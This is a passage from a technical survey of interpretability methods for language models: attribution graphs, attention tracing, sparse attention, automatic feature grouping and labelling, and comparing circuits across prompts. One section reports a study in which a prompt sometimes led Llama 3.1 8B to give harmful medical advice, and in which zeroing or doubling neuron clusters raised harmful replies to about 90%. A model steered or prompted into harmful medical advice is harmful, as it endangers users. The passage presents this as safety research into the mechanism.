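OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has since built graphs using a related idea. Its complete replacement models use transcoders for the MLP layers and units called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) for the attention layers. A Lorsa unit works like a small attention head that moves a narrow piece of information and is active on few tokens. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, using the Dallas prompt as their example.

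Each active Lorsa unit is a node in the graph, so attention appears as a separate step instead of as part of an edge. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, selecting one of these nodes also shows the feature pairs that contributed most to its attention and the marginal contributions of single features. In the invented example, the marginal contribution of "Aunt" is the sum of its row, 3 + 0.4 = 3.4. Marginals make a shorter list than pairs, but they don't show which feature on the other side "Aunt" matched.

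The extra nodes make the graph much larger. The dictionaries that Neuronpedia hosts have about 16,000 Lorsa units per layer, with 64 active at a time. Over the model's 28 layers, that adds nearly 1,800 nodes per token before pruning. The graph also contains approximation errors from both the attention and MLP layers, the problem that led Kamath and colleagues to choose a different design.

The approach can trace the mechanism behind "Aunt Sally", at least in a very small model. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined Lorsa units with transcoders in a two-layer transformer and obtained a clear graph of how the model completes repeated sequences. The model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour. For the multiple-choice question, the feature pairs could show a match with "correct answer" features if the dictionaries contain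 them. Tracing how the model recognised the right year would still depend on how much of that step ended up in error nodes.

### Training the model to attend less

Another option is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued the training of GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo with a gate on every attention weight:

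weightᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼ · softmax(scores)ᵢⱼ, where gᵢⱼ is 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ) and otherwise 0

Here qᵢ is the query at position i, kⱼ is the key at position j, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A closed gate blocks the connection completely, which softmax can't do because its weights can become tiny but never reach zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target. A multiplier balances the two automatically, giving sparsity more weight whenever the loss is under the target.

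The researchers set the target loss slightly above each model's original loss, at 3.50 versus 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 versus 2.25 for OLMo. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, which is fewer than ten per head on a passage of 64 tokens. OLMo kept 0.44% and largely retained its performance on a range of benchmarks.

They then trained CLTs on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 and compared ten pruned graphs. To find a head's share of an edge, they blocked the gradient through that head and measured how much the edge's weight changed. In the sparse model, 90% of an edge's attribution came from 3.4 times fewer heads on average than in the original, and 16.1 times fewer connections between positions. The analysis took minutes per graph instead of hours because software can skip every closed gate.

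On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the connection from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. All five attended from the last token to "large". "Opposite" and "large" features shaped the heads' keys, while features for bracketed tokens shaped their queries. Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with what Kamath and colleagues found for a French version of the prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the match is loose, because in Claude the "opposite" features that mattered were on the query side.

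Sparse attention adds no nodes to the graph, and the CLTs for both versions of GPT-2 had replacement scores above 80%. It also makes the mechanism behind "Aunt Sally" easier to see. When the models copied a sequence of letters, 9 heads explained 90% of the sparse GPT-2's behaviour, compared with 61 in the original, and their attention patterns were cleaner. But sparsity only reduces the number of scores to explain, and someone still has to divide those scores into feature pairs. The multiple-choice case remains untested because GPT-2 is too weak for it and training a CLT for OLMo was too expensive.

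The main drawback is that the graph explains only the retrained model. Two models can have nearly the same loss but work differently inside, so a clear circuit in the sparse GPT-2 is only a hypothesis about the original. The method would be more useful for a developer willing to deploy the sparse version.

### Transcoders for queries and keys

The features in a general-purpose dictionary describe everything in the residual stream, although a head uses only part of it to decide where to attend. A dictionary trained to reproduce all the queries and keys also captures unneeded detail, as *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* points out. Suppose one position scores 5 and another scores −10. Lowering the second score to −20 barely changes the attention pattern, because that position's attention weight was already about 0.0000003. A dictionary that captures this difference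 wastes capacity, so the post proposes reconstructing only the parts of the queries and keys that most affect the attention pattern.

*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) applied a version of this idea throughout GPT-2. Each layer has one transcoder for queries and another for keys, both reading the residual stream. For each head, the active query features add up to a reconstructed query q̂, and the active key features add up to a reconstructed key k̂. The score is then q̂ · k̂ / 8, where 8 is the square root of 64, the number of entries in each vector. Other transcoders replace the value computation and the MLP layers, so every layer of the model has a sparse substitute.

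Only about 10 to 20 query or key features are active per token, which leaves 100 to 400 feature pairs for each score. Jermyn and colleagues had proposed reducing this number further by allowing each query feature to interact with only one key feature, so that the number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of features.

This approach adds several sets of nodes to each layer, and a reader has to work out how the query, key, value and MLP features are related. It also adds a source of error that frozen graphs avoid. If the transcoders get a score wrong, the head attends to the wrong place and every later layer receives the wrong information. GPT-2 can complete repeated names, so the method could trace the "Aunt Sally" example, but the multiple-choice question needs a more capable model.

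For larger models, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small sets of directions that queries and keys use for a particular property, such as a word's category, and divides the attention scores among them. The method needs no sparse dictionaries and works on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, but a researcher must choose the property in advance.

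## Grouping units and describing the groups automatically

An attribution graph usually has too many nodes to read one by one, whether they are features, neurons or attention units. By mid-2026, three teams had automated the grouping and labelling that researchers first did by hand. Each team defines similarity between units differently, so their methods can sort the same units into different groups.

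### What the members of a group have in common

A supernode is a group of units that a reader treats as a single node because they play the same role. "The same role" has at least four possible meanings:

- The units have the same cause: the same parts of the prompt activate them.
- They have the same effect: they raise and lower the same output words.
- They have the same meaning: one description fits them all.
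- They give the same result under intervention: suppressing or amplifying any of them changes the output in the same way.

These criteria can conflict. Patel and colleagues list a feature in the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B that is normally active on "capital" in texts about finance. It differs in meaning from a feature for seats of government, but the word "capital" in the prompt activates both.

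Units with the same cause can have opposite effects. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", and one adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" while the other subtracts 2. If they are grouped, setting the group to zero lowers the logit by only 1, so the group can seem unimportant even though each neuron has a larger effect on its own.

Even units that share both cause and effect may belong in separate groups. If "Dallas" units activate "Texas" units, which activate "say Austin" units, then they all depend on the word "Dallas" and make "Austin" a more likely output. Putting them in one group would hide the intermediate step. Grouping can also create loops that the original graph doesn't have. If A activates B and B activates C, a group containing A and C both activates B and receives input from it.

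The right way to group units therefore depends on what the groups are for. Steering a model requires grouping units that have the same effect, but following its reasoning also requires putting units from successive steps in separate groups.

### Writing and scoring descriptions

A group also needs a label. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced a way to write descriptions of single neurons and test them without a person:

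1. Run the model on many passages and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show another language model, the explainer, some passages on which the neuron is active, and have it write a short description.
3. Give a third model, the simulator, the description and some text, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

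Suppose a neuron's real activations on the words "flight", "Dallas", "Texas" and "Paris" are 0, 4, 8 and 0. A simulator given the description "Texas and its cities" might predict 0, 8, 8 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.90 with the real activations. Given "cities", it might predict 0, 8, 0 and 8, for a correlation of −0.30. The first description scores well even though it leaves out that the neuron responds more to "Texas" than to "Dallas".

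In 2023, OpenAI used this method, with GPT-4 as the explainer, to describe all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Its announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, acknowledged that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those people wrote. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* explains that the simulator predicts activations. The score therefore tests whether a description captures when a neuron is active, but not how the neuron affects the output.

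### Grouping by causes and effects

*ADAG* groups units that have both the same cause and the same effect. It criticizes the two usual kinds of evidence about a unit, which are the text that activates it and the words its output vector directly promotes. Both describe the unit at the token where it is active, although its activity may depend on much earlier tokens and affect much later ones.

To measure how common this is, they took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found the web passages on which each was most active. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. Early neurons also tended to affect distant positions. More than half of the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the next word was at an earlier position than the one where the model made its prediction.

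The system first traces a circuit of neurons on every prompt in a set of related prompts, using RelP. For each neuron on each prompt, it then computes an attribution profile, which consists of two lists:

- the input attribution, which gives each prompt token's contribution to the neuron's activation;
- the output contribution, which gives the amount the neuron added to the logit of each of the five most likely next words.

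Both lists include indirect routes through other neurons. The input list leaves out the start-of-text marker, because it would otherwise receive most of the attribution in later layers.

To compare two neurons, ADAG takes the cosine similarity of their input lists and, separately, of their output lists. The cosine similarity of lists p and q is p · q / (‖p‖ ‖q‖), where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, if one neuron adds 4 to "Austin" and 3 to "Texas" while another adds 3 to "Austin" and 4 to "Texas", their output similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

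The system sets any negative similarity to zero and combines the two values, a for inputs and b for outputs, with the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

If a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, the result is 1.08 / 1.5 = 0.72, close to the ordinary average of 0.75. If a = 0.9 and b = −0.8, the −0.8 is replaced by 0, so the result is 0. Two neurons that respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions therefore get a similarity of 0. The harmonic mean is also low for pairs that match in only one respect. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18.

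The final similarity of two neurons is the average of their similarities on the prompts where both appear, or zero if they never appear together. If they appear together on only one prompt, their final similarity is their similarity on that prompt.

Spectral clustering then turns the table of similarities S into groups. It treats the neurons as points in a network, joined by links whose strength is their similarity, and looks for sets with strong links inside and weak links to the rest. Let D be a diagonal matrix containing each neuron's total similarity to the others. The algorithm computes

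L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

and finds the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. If the network consisted of k unconnected pieces, these eigenvectors would mark out the pieces exactly. In a real network, they give each neuron k coordinates, and strongly linked neurons usually end up close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the neurons into k groups by position. A person still has to choose k.

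The developers compared this procedure with alternatives on questions about state capitals. The table shows the results with 64 groups. The first measure is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean, so lower values mean the groups are closer in size. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how much closer neurons are to their own group than to the nearest other group. The last column gives the share of neuron pairs in the same group that have effects of opposite sign on every output word.

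| Method | Variation in size | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, spectral clustering with D | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, spectral clustering with D | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, spectral clustering without dividing by D | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, spectral clustering without dividing by D | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| k-means directly on the profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

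Dividing by D matters more than the choice of mean. Without it, group sizes become very unequal and opposing neurons end up together even with the harmonic mean. Two neurons with a similarity of zero have no direct link, but they can still end up in the same group through shared neighbours. The chosen method keeps opposing neurons apart best, but its silhouette of 0.19 means the groups are not clearly separated. The silhouette also uses the same profiles as the clustering, so it can't show whether the profiles capture a neuron's role.

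To describe a group, ADAG averages its members' profiles and applies the explainer–simulator method twice. For inputs, the explainer receives prompts with the most important tokens marked. For outputs, it receives possible next words with scores from −10 to 10, and the simulator predicts those scores from the description. ADAG generates several descriptions, keeps the best-scoring input and output descriptions, and has another model condense the two into a label of one to three words. Groups that suppress words get labels such as "not[southern capitals]".

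The developers tested the descriptions on eight groups that researchers had assembled by hand for the Dallas question. An expert also wrote descriptions, using the same evidence as the explainer. On inputs, the expert's descriptions averaged 0.779 and the machine's 0.774. On outputs, the expert's averaged 0.648 and the machine's 0.812. However, each machine description was the best of 20 candidates, chosen by the same score used in the comparison. Going from 5 to 20 candidates had substantially improved the input scores, so some of the machine's advantage on outputs may come from this selection. There were also large differences within individual groups that don't show in the averages. On the inputs of the "say Austin" group, the expert scored 0.665 and the machine 0.437.

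The full pipeline then sorted the neurons for all the capitals questions into 64 groups. On the Dallas question, Llama's probability for "Austin" was 96.5%. The developers set each of the 25 groups in that circuit to zero in turn:

- Without "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%.
- Without "Dallas Texas", "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.
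- Without "not[southern capitals]", "Austin" rose to 98.4%.
- Without any one of the other 22 groups, "Austin" stayed between 87.9% and 96.9%.

These effects fit the labels, and the small effects of the other 22 groups suggest that the larger ones aren't just the result of disturbing the network. The groups can also help explain mistakes. On a question whose correct answer was Atlanta, zeroing the group "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the top answer, while zeroing any other group left the wrong answer, "Georgia", on top.

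But the Dallas circuit has a single "Dallas Texas" group, whereas the manual grouping kept the city and the state apart. The merger probably happens because the profiles measure total effects. Neurons for "Dallas" and "Texas" both depend on the word "Dallas" and both promote Texan answers, so their profiles are similar. The automatic grouping finds the neurons that matter but hides the intermediate step from Dallas to Texas, which is why the prompt interested researchers.

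The labels can also mislead. On Qwen3 32B, zeroing a group labeled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1% on the Dallas question. *ADAG* elsewhere describes it as a broad group for capitals, which fits the result much better. Group 8 in the Llama experiment is labeled "not[factual city answers]" in one table and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in another.

Two-digit addition was harder. The developers traced all 10,000 sums and formed 256 groups. One was labeled "sums near 42" but was active for sums around both 40 and 140. On 18 + 24, neither zeroing nor doubling any single group changed the top answer. Some smaller effects fit the labels. For example, zeroing a group active on even sums raised the probabilities of the odd numbers 41 and 43 from almost nothing to 2.8% and 1.5%. The model probably computes the answer in several ways, so removing one group is not enough to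 change it.

### Grouping by responses to probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo group features by the words they activate on in a few specially written prompts. Their method, probe prompting, begins with the features that together account for 95% of the influence in a graph. A language model identifies the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short probes about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin".

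The probes help distinguish features that look alike on the original prompt. One feature in the Dallas graph is active only on the final "is", so it might just detect that word. But on the probes, it is active on "is", "the" and "as", most strongly just before the word "capital", so it is a "say capital" feature.

For each feature, software records where its activity peaks on each probe, how consistent the peaks are and how widely the activity spreads. Fixed rules use this record, the feature's activation signature, to assign one of four roles. The first rule that fits decides:

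1. A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the probes, and on no other word, detects that word.
2. A feature from layer 7 or later that peaks mainly on function words such as "is" or "the" is a "say X" feature.
3. A feature whose activity spreads across the text represents a relationship.
4. Most remaining features represent a broader concept.

Features in the first and last roles are named after the content word on which they are most active. A "say X" feature is named after a content word within seven tokens of its peak activation. Features with the same role and name form a group.

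The rules are easy to check because every assignment can be traced to a particular threshold. Changing any of the main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. But the four roles are a simplification. When Birardi and Paulo clustered the signatures of about 8,000 features, the best number of clusters by standard criteria was between 8 and 13. The rules also depend on a list of 87 English function words, and they gave incoherent results on a French prompt until the researchers added French words.

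On the Dallas prompt, the method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say (Texas)" and "say (Austin)". Unlike ADAG, it put the city and the state in separate groups. The resulting graph had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for a human annotation of 21 features. Including more features tends to raise both scores, so the higher scores are weak evidence of better groups.

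Swaps like the earlier one of Texas for California are a better test. Attention isn't frozen during a swap, and the swap succeeds if the new answer appears in the text the model writes. Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B across four tasks: naming a state's capital, the author of a book with a given character, the founder of the company behind a product, and a painter's first name.

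They compared their groups with two controls. One used random features from outside the groups, with the same number in each layer. The other used the graph's most influential features, adding features until their total influence matched that of the groups.

| Task | Pairs | Groups, best setting | Random features | Most influential features | Groups, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% | 31.4% |
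| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% | 23.5% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% | 4.4% |

In the column of best settings, a pair counts as a success if any of seven combinations of concepts worked, with the strength adjusted when the default failed. In the capitals task, the software could change the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination of these. The controls had fewer options, with three feature sets for the random control and one for the influence control, although the strength could also be adjusted for both.

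At the default setting, with one attempt each, the groups still did better than random features, which succeeded in 4.6%, 0.0%, 0.5% and 0.0% of swaps. The capitals figure is puzzling, because choosing the best of several attempts shouldn't lower a success rate from 4.6% to 0.7%. The evidence for the groups is therefore strong for capitals and products but weaker for books, where success depended heavily on choosing the right combination. For paintings, the influence control covered only 56 pairs, on which the groups succeeded 16.1% of the time and the control 7.1%. This difference could be due to chance.

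Changing more of the relevant features often made the swaps less successful. For books, changing the book and author features worked for 66.7% of pairs, but also changing the character features reduced this to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the character features represent the model's input, while the book and author features represent what it should output. A group with an accurate label can therefore still be the wrong one to steer.

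Removing the original answer is much easier than producing the new one. In the capitals task, random interventions removed the original answer 83.4% of the time, nearly as often as interventions on labelled groups (92.8%). In the other three tasks, random interventions removed it more often. The disappearance of the original answer is therefore weak evidence for a label, unless comparable interventions leave that answer in place.

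Human-made groups were available only for the Dallas graph. Birardi and Paulo tested both these and the automatic groups by trying to change the answers for the other 49 states to "Austin". The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human-made groups for 38. When they shuffled the labels on the human-made groups, none of the swaps worked. Amplifying the most influential features without using labels succeeded for at most six states, even with 100 features at once.

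This is good evidence that the automatic labels pick out useful features, but not that the automatic groups are equivalent to human ones. Swaps using the automatic groups amplified about 97 features on average, compared with four for the human groups, and usually needed a stronger intervention. Both conditions also used the automatic method to choose which features to suppress, so the comparison tests only the groups for Texas.

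The failures show where labels are too broad. When the researchers tried to change the answer for Windows to the founder of Oculus, amplifying the "company" features made the model write "Rift", the name of an Oculus product. Features labelled "Kansas" once produced the city of Hutchinson instead of the capital, Topeka. Some successes are also doubtful. One painting swap counted because "Claude" appeared, although its probability peaked at about 6% and the original painter's name remained more likely.

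The labels are also less stable for some tasks than others. When the same feature appeared in the graphs of two states, the method put it in the same group 76.6% of the time and in an unrelated group 7.3% of the time. For books, it put the feature in an unrelated group 39.7% of the time, which the researchers attribute partly to trouble matching literary names.

### Grouping by description

The method of Patel and colleagues groups units by meaning. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five passages that activate it and from the words it most promotes and suppresses. The same model then sorts the descriptions in three phases:

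1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes groups and assigns the features to them.
2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, rarely creating a new group.
3. It reviews the result, dropping irrelevant groups, merging equivalent ones and moving misplaced features.

At every phase, the annotator also receives the original prompt and the traced model's three most likely next words. Its instructions spell out much of what human annotators decide by judgement. It must separate features that represent a concept, features that promote a word for it, and features that suppress it. It should leave features for grammar and punctuation ungrouped, and divide the other features as finely as the prompt requires. On the Dallas prompt, for example, it might group features for several neighbouring states together but keep those for Texas separate.

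Patel and colleagues compared the groups with human annotations of 15 Gemma-2-2B graphs. The prompts covered acronyms, small sums, grammar, analogies and facts in three languages. For each group, a language model first wrote a description of the whole group from descriptions of its members. It then took two tests:

- In feature detection, it had to find the one member of the group among ten feature descriptions, so chance is 10%.
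- In text detection, it had to find the five passages that activate members of the group among ten passages, so chance is 50%.

| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | not given |

Text detection shows no clear difference between human and automatic groups. Feature detection favours the automatic groups, but the test is biased towards them in two ways. First, the automatic method groups features by their descriptions, and the test then checks whether those descriptions match. Second, the wrong options came from ungrouped features in the same graph. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so they may have left out many that would fit their groups, which would make the wrong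 options harder to reject. Feature detection still favoured the automatic groups when Patel and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, but changing the judge removes neither bias.

Their second experiment tested whether the method finds a step that doesn't appear in the prompt. They wrote 100 prompts about capitals, 50 with a US state as the hidden step and 50 with another country. The method produced a group for the right state or country for 97 prompts. Of the other three graphs, two contained relevant features that the method missed, and one contained none after pruning.

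The annotator could have inferred "Texas" from the prompt and the predicted answer without looking at the features. Its instructions are to take names from the descriptions, but we can't tell from the count of 97 whether it always did. Interventions provide better evidence. Doubling the features in these groups raised the probability of the right capital and setting them to zero lowered it, even on prompts where the model had originally answered incorrectly. The annotator must therefore have chosen features that affected the answer, however it arrived at the name.

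On about 200 addition prompts, the method failed to explain the computation. Earlier work had found that models combine one path that computes the exact last digit with another that estimates the size of the sum. The automatic groups had labels such as "plus sign", "digit tokens" and "year digits". Only 12 of the 1,885 labels described anything like an arithmetic mechanism, while 65% referred to tokens in the prompt and 29% to producing a number.

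These groups nevertheless scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. A group of features that all respond to digits is coherent and easy to recognise, even if it explains nothing about addition. High scores on such tests therefore don't mean that a graph's labels explain the computation.

ADAG had produced more informative labels for addition, such as "sums near 42". One likely reason is that it compared neurons across all 10,000 sums. Patel and colleagues described features from passages of general text, where a feature that detects certain sums may be most active on dates or prices. The difference could also come from the choice of neurons or the larger model.

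Patel and colleagues also applied their method to graphs of neurons for the 100 capitals prompts. It placed 21.6% of the neurons in groups, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. On a question about Burlington, the feature graph had a "Vermont" group but the neuron graph didn't. Patel and colleagues take the low share as a sign that many neurons don't represent a clear concept. It may also reflect the evidence they used, since some neurons have a clear effect on the output even though the passages that activate them seem unrelated.

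### What the three methods leave out

| Method | Evidence for the grouping | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| *ADAG* | effects of the prompt on each unit, and of each unit on the output, across related prompts | direct edges between units |
| Birardi and Paulo | words on which each feature peaks in the probes, and its layer | edges, measured effects on the output |
| Patel and colleagues | written descriptions, the prompt and the likely next words | edges, layers, token positions |

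All three methods use a graph or circuit to decide which units matter, but none uses the edges to group them. ADAG calculates edges but uses them only to draw the final diagram. Edges could help split the merged "Dallas Texas" group, because a "Dallas" neuron that activates a "Texas" neuron is likely to belong to an earlier step, even if their total effects are similar. People routinely use this information when they trace a graph backwards from the answer.

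Token position matters for a similar reason. A feature active at the word "capital" may recognise that word, while the same feature at the final "is" may help choose an answer. An annotator that sees only one description for both positions has no reason to separate them. The problem also affects circuit discovery. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that existing methods assume a circuit is the same at every position.

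The methods use interventions only to test groups after forming them, so a group can contain units that have no effect on the answer, or that work against each other when changed together. Using interventions from the start would require many more model runs, but a method could instead test its initial groups and split those that don't behave as their labels predict.

It isn't clear which method works best, because none of the three teams compared its groups with another team's. ADAG was tested mainly on Llama neurons, and the other two methods mainly on Gemma features from different kinds of transcoder. Birardi and Paulo's swap test works on groups from any source, so it could compare all three methods on the same graphs, at least for questions where a successful swap produces a known answer.

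## From one prompt to many: combined graphs and prompt-independent weights

Grouping and labelling make a graph quicker to read, but each graph still covers only one prompt. To learn how a model adds numbers or recalls capitals in general, researchers have either traced many prompts and compared the results, or read the connections between features from the model's weights, which are the same for every prompt.

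### Traces and algorithms

An attribution graph is like an execution trace, a printout of every step a program takes on one input. It doesn't contain the program itself, the rule that produces the right steps for any input.

Ameisen and colleagues traced the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The lookup feature for 6 + 9 activates features for sums ending in 5, and combined with rough estimates of the sum's size, these give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which is about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. (Suppressing the final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the neat explanation of the 98 may be partly luck.)

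A graph for 57 + 39 would probably have the same outline, with a different lookup feature in the middle. Neither graph would show how many lookup features the model has or whether they cover every pair of digits, and we need to know both to explain how the model computes x + y. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues propose merging graphs from many prompts automatically, but list this as an open problem.

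The simplest way to merge graphs is to average their edges, but their nodes often don't match. The twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" had no active feature in common. If a different feature contributed 1.2 to the answer on each prompt, each would average only 0.1 across the twelve, and pruning might remove them all. Positions cause a similar problem, because a node is a feature at a particular token position and prompts differ in length.

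Merging features into labelled groups before averaging helps with both problems, but the average can still hide alternative routes. Suppose a model reaches "Austin" through "Texas" on half of the prompts and through a memorised link from "Dallas" on the other half, and the route in use always contributes 2. The averaged graph gives each route a contribution of 1, as if the model used both at half strength on every prompt, when it actually used only one at a time. An edge of +2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the rest would average to zero. Keeping the graphs separate and studying how they vary is therefore safer.

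### One prompt in 150 versions

*ADAG* includes a study of this kind. Earlier researchers had found a prompt that sometimes led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice, and had reworded parts of it to make 150 variants with similar meanings. The rate of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 88.5% across the variants. *ADAG* traces each variant from the last token before the model's reply. Each of its 20 clusters can be compared across all the variants because a neuron is the same unit in every prompt and the clustering uses all the prompts at once.

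Attribution to two clusters was strongly correlated with the rate of harmful answers. One had a label about redirecting the user to safety, and variants with more attribution to it produced fewer harmful answers (r = −0.70). The rate of harmful answers rose with attribution to the other cluster, which responded mainly to a word unrelated to medicine (r = +0.71).

The researchers then steered the clusters on the original prompt and had a language model judge 50 replies at each setting. Without steering, 28% of the replies were harmful. Zeroing the first cluster raised this to 88%, and doubling the second raised it to 90%. The opposite changes lowered it to 20% and 12%, though with only 50 replies the fall to 20% could be due to chance. Zeroing the first cluster also made 21% of replies incoherent, up from 5%, but general disruption is unlikely to explain such a large rise in harmful replies.

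Two other clusters had correlations of −0.57 and −0.41, which suggests that they protect against harmful answers. But setting either one to zero eliminated harmful answers, and doubling the second raised their rate to 52%. *ADAG* suggests that the second cluster has a general role in following instructions. Comparing graphs across variants is a good way to find clusters worth testing, but a correlation doesn't establish what a cluster does.

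### Counting patterns in the wiring

Graphs that share no nodes can still be connected in similar ways. Biologists compare gene networks by counting network motifs, which are small patterns of connections that occur more often than expected by chance. One such pattern is the feedforward loop, where A affects C both directly and through B. The Dallas graph contains one, because "Dallas" features activate "Austin" features both directly and through "Texas" features.

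Judging whether a motif is common requires a null model, which estimates how often the motif would appear by chance. The null model is usually a set of random graphs in which every node keeps its original number of incoming and outgoing edges. If a real graph has 120 feedforward loops and its random versions average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, the real count is 4 standard deviations above the random average.

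An informal analysis counted how often each possible three-node pattern appears in 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia, which cover arithmetic, code, factual recall and other tasks. It compared each graph with 1,000 randomly rewired versions. Feedforward loops were more common in all 99 graphs than in the rewired versions, by an average of 25.7 standard deviations.

This number is hard to interpret. Edges in an attribution graph only run forward, so the graph has no cycles, and any three nodes that all connect to each other must form a feedforward loop. A fair null model should therefore have no cycles either. The rewiring was supposed to prevent cycles, but the analysis also found that they were rarer than chance in 98% of the graphs, which is possible only if some rewired versions contained them. At least part of the excess of feedforward loops may just reflect the forward flow of information.

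The counts also did little to distinguish tasks. The average profiles of different task types had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.998, and a test with shuffled task labels found no sign that graphs for the same task formed distinct groups. The intensity of some motifs varied with the task, but the task categories were coarse and some had few graphs. For now, motif counts seem more useful for spotting an unusual graph than for explaining what a model does.

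### Families of circuits

A more informative comparison requires nodes that exist on every prompt, such as attention heads and MLP layers. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits made of these nodes. Like QK attributions, its method, ACC++, explains why each head attends where it does, but it takes its units from the head's own weights instead of a learned dictionary.

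The score for attending from position i to position j is xᵢᵀ W xⱼ. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple parts, turns this into

score = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

Each k pairs a direction uₖ at the attending position with a direction vₖ at the position it attends to, and σₖ is the strength of the pair. ACC++ then works backwards from the answer:

1. Choose a head that contributes to the answer and a pair of positions between which it attends.
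2. Write the residual stream at each position as a sum of the outputs of earlier components.
3. Split every output into its parts along the directions uₖ or vₖ. Each part is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients, and remove them from the top until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the attention.
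5. Repeat the process for the earlier heads in the trace.

ACC++ needs one forward pass of the model and no contrasting prompt. On the "Mary and John" task, its circuits in GPT-2 small averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version of the method. Its main limitation is that it can identify an MLP layer as the source of a signal but doesn't trace what caused the layer to produce it.

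Franco and colleagues traced many prompts of this type, using 15 different wordings. Half of the prompts named the recipient first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to") and half named the recipient second ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"). To compare two circuits, the researchers listed each circuit's edges, together with the directions they use, and calculated the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. If two circuits have 150 items each and share 100, there are 200 distinct items and the distance is 0.5.

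The circuits fell into families, which differed between models. GPT-2 small had two families, one for each order of the names, and the wording made no clear difference. Pythia-160M, a small open research model, had more families, and they corresponded to differences in wording.

The two families in GPT-2 share many components, including a head in layer 9 that copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence, but the signals that direct this head differ greatly between the families. When the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark the name with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair", and the layer 9 head finds the name by that mark. This can't work when the recipient comes first, so the head relies on vaguer signals about repetition and parallel structure. An averaged circuit would show one head with a mixture of inputs and hide the two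 ways of finding the name.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a multilingual model on prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, and the Spanish and Portuguese circuits overlapped most. The distance between circuits also correlated with how distantly related the languages are (r = 0.88), though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

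The descriptions of the signals are less well supported than the families. A language model wrote the descriptions from example passages. In a statistical test, only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in the larger Gemma-2-2B had a description that distinguished those passages from random ones. Franco and colleagues also did not test whether a circuit from one family would work on the other family's prompts.

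### When word frequency changes the circuit

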